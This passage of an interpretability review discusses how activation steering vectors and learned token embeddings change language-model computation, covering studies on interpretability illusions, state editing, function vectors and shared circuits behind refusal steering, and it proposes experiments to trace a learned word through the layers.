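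Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that overlaps with the AxBench team, disputed this in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it covers explanations most researchers would accept, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their patches. They dispute how often such cases arise and what to call them, but they do not show that successful steering is enough to prove that the model normally uses the same pathway. Gradient descent optimizes a vector only to produce the desired answers, so a supervised steering vector or a learned word could also rely on a dormant pathway.

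Finding where a model holds information may not reveal the best place to intervene either. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied methods that rewrite a fact by changing the weights of one layer. A common way to locate a fact is to corrupt the prompt, restore the original activations at one layer at a time and see which layer brings back the right answer. Locating a fact this way did not predict which layer would be best to edit. The experiments changed weights, so they are only indirect evidence about steering vectors.

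### An edit that the model builds on

A stronger test is whether the model uses the edited value in later steps. Suppose a model keeps a running count and has just written 5, and an edit changes its internal value to 6. The model should then write 12 if the next step is to double the count, or 9 if the next step is to add 3. A vector that only made the answer 12 more likely would do so in both cases.

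In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran such a test. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to track a state through a series of moves and write the new state after each one. The state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit in the residual stream at layer 12, at the token where the model had written it, and left the text unchanged.

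In two versions of the task, the model's next state followed from the edited bit 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for similar edits in other directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match. This is good evidence that the model uses these directions to store the state, at least after training that required it to write the state down.

They then steered the same model with a *function vector*, an average of the outputs of the attention heads that contribute most to a task. It produced the target state in 64% of new examples in the first version of the task, compared with 80% for the edit. Despite these fairly similar success rates, the function vector was about twice as large as the edit, and at most 13.4% of its energy (squared length) lay in the directions that held the state.

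A final experiment tested whether steering recreates the activation a model has when it performs a task unaided. The task was translating English to Spanish for Llama and putting verbs into the past tense for Qwen. The researchers gave each model prompts with correct word pairs and prompts with the same words mismatched, then copied the last token's activation from the correct prompts into the mismatched ones. Copying it at the steering layer alone had less than 2% of the effect of copying it at that layer and every later one.

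The function vectors produced 54% of that effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts. At natural size, they were about as ineffective as the single copy. The direction mattered in Llama, but in Qwen vectors of the same length in several other directions also worked. The function vectors therefore controlled the answer without restoring the model's normal state at that point.

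Shih and colleagues chose one task per model because steering worked well there, so the result does not show how common this is. It may also not apply to CAA at ordinary strengths, because a difference in means at strength 1 is by construction as long as the average natural difference, although engineers usually add it at many positions. The single copy may have failed because one corrected activation is too little to outweigh the scrambled examples, which the later layers can still read.

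### Different vectors, similar routes

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found that different steering vectors for refusal work through largely the same parts of the model. This is evidence against the idea that every successful vector exploits its own accidental pathway. The researchers ran three small models with and without steering and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference in output. About 10% of the connections from the steering layer onwards were enough to recover 85% of the effect.

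In two of the models, a difference in means was compared with two supervised vectors, one trained with a likelihood loss and one with a preference loss. The three vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections they relied on overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and the connections found for one vector also worked for the others. Later layers therefore seem to have a common way of producing refusals, which quite different vectors can trigger.

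The most important connections led into attention values and feed-forward networks, and almost none led into queries or keys. Steering worked nearly as well when the researchers froze all attention weights at their unsteered levels. This is consistent with applying the vector at every position, which can change the content that attention passes on without changing the attention weights. A learned word occupies a single position, so its effect may depend more on how strongly later tokens attend to it.

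The search covered only the part of the model after the steering layer. It traces how the effect of a refusal vector spreads from there, so it cannot show where the model first detects that a request is harmful.

How a steering vector improves reasoning depends on the layer where it is added. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a separate vector for each layer, added one at an early layer, and measured the change it caused at later layers. That change was nearly at right angles to the vectors trained for those later layers, so an early vector does not simply turn into the later ones as it passes through the network.

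Even at one layer and one position, training can find several different vectors that work. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined models that had to learn what a codename stands for, for example that "City 12345" is London. It trained a steering vector at the codename's last token, which is close to training a learned word. Subtracting the codename's activation from that of "London" gave another vector that also worked well at early layers. But the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity to this difference vector, and those trained from different random starts also differed from one another. The direction of a working vector therefore does not, by itself, identify the model's representation of London.

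### The embedding as a key

These results suggest how learned words may differ from steering vectors. An input embedding may contain little of the concept itself but set off computation in every layer, with the frozen weights supplying the rest. The early layers can combine the embedding with a nearby "not", retrieve facts associated with it, and pass the result to later layers. The Eiffel Tower token fits this description well.

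A vector added at layer 13 bypasses the first twelve layers. Attention does not carry it back to them, because each layer attends only to activations at its own level. The vector affects these earlier layers only after the model has generated a new token under steering and processes it as input. Until then, the vector has to provide the concept in a form that the later layers can use directly. A word passes through every layer, so a single word may be enough to call up a complex concept that no vector at a middle layer could express. However, a vector might work even if no input ever produces its direction.

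The comparison with a key doesn't fit every learned embedding. One that has memorized a text is more like a store of that text. If training gives an embedding such a large norm that the early layers barely change its direction, it would reach the middle layers almost intact and act much like a steering vector at one position. Whether a given learned word works as a key therefore has to be tested experimentally, and showing that it controls answers is not enough.

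### Tracing a learned word

A direct test would follow the word through the model. For brevity, a researcher could run the same requests with ~short and with "accurate", its starting word, and subtract the activations at each layer l:

D_l = h_l(with ~short) − h_l(with "accurate")

This difference starts as δ at the word's position and at zero everywhere else, where it grows only as attention carries over the word's effect. If D_l at the word's position keeps the direction of δ through the early layers, those layers add little, which would count against the key explanation. The researcher could also compare D_l at the positions where the answer begins with v_l, the difference in means between short and long answers at the same layer.

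Cosine similarity would be a weak basis for that comparison because it ignores which parts of D_l later layers use. Let v_l be (1, 0). If D_l is (3, 4), the cosine is 0.6, but if later layers use only the second coordinate, the word's effect does not depend on v_l. If D_l is (1, 10) and later layers use only the first coordinate, the effect depends entirely on v_l, though the cosine is about 0.1. This is a practical concern, since the refusal vectors above have low cosine similarities but share connections.

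Interventions would be more informative:

- **Remove the vector's direction.** The researcher subtracts the part of each activation that lies along v_l while ~short is in the prompt. If answers return to their usual length, the word depends on that direction. If they stay short, it has another route.
- **Transplant the difference.** Adding D_l to a prompt without the word tests whether the effect is already present at that layer and those positions.
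- **Freeze attention.** Keeping the attention weights from the run with "accurate" shows whether ~short needs to attract more attention or only to change what later tokens receive.

Running the same tests on "lack" and on a written request for brevity would show whether all three share a route.

None of the studies of learned words discussed here has made this comparison, and Sastre and Rosá list the effect of their tokens on internal activations as an open question. In related work on vectors, *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) added trained vectors at early or late layers for a sentiment task and measured properties of the activations at each layer. Both kinds moved these measurements towards those of a model with examples in its prompt, although late vectors shaped the activations differently. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, came closer to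 the comparison by searching for input text that produces activations like those under a steering vector for German. The text reproduced the vector's behaviour almost perfectly. Because the search optimised the text to match those activations, it is still unknown whether a word trained only on example answers would produce them too.
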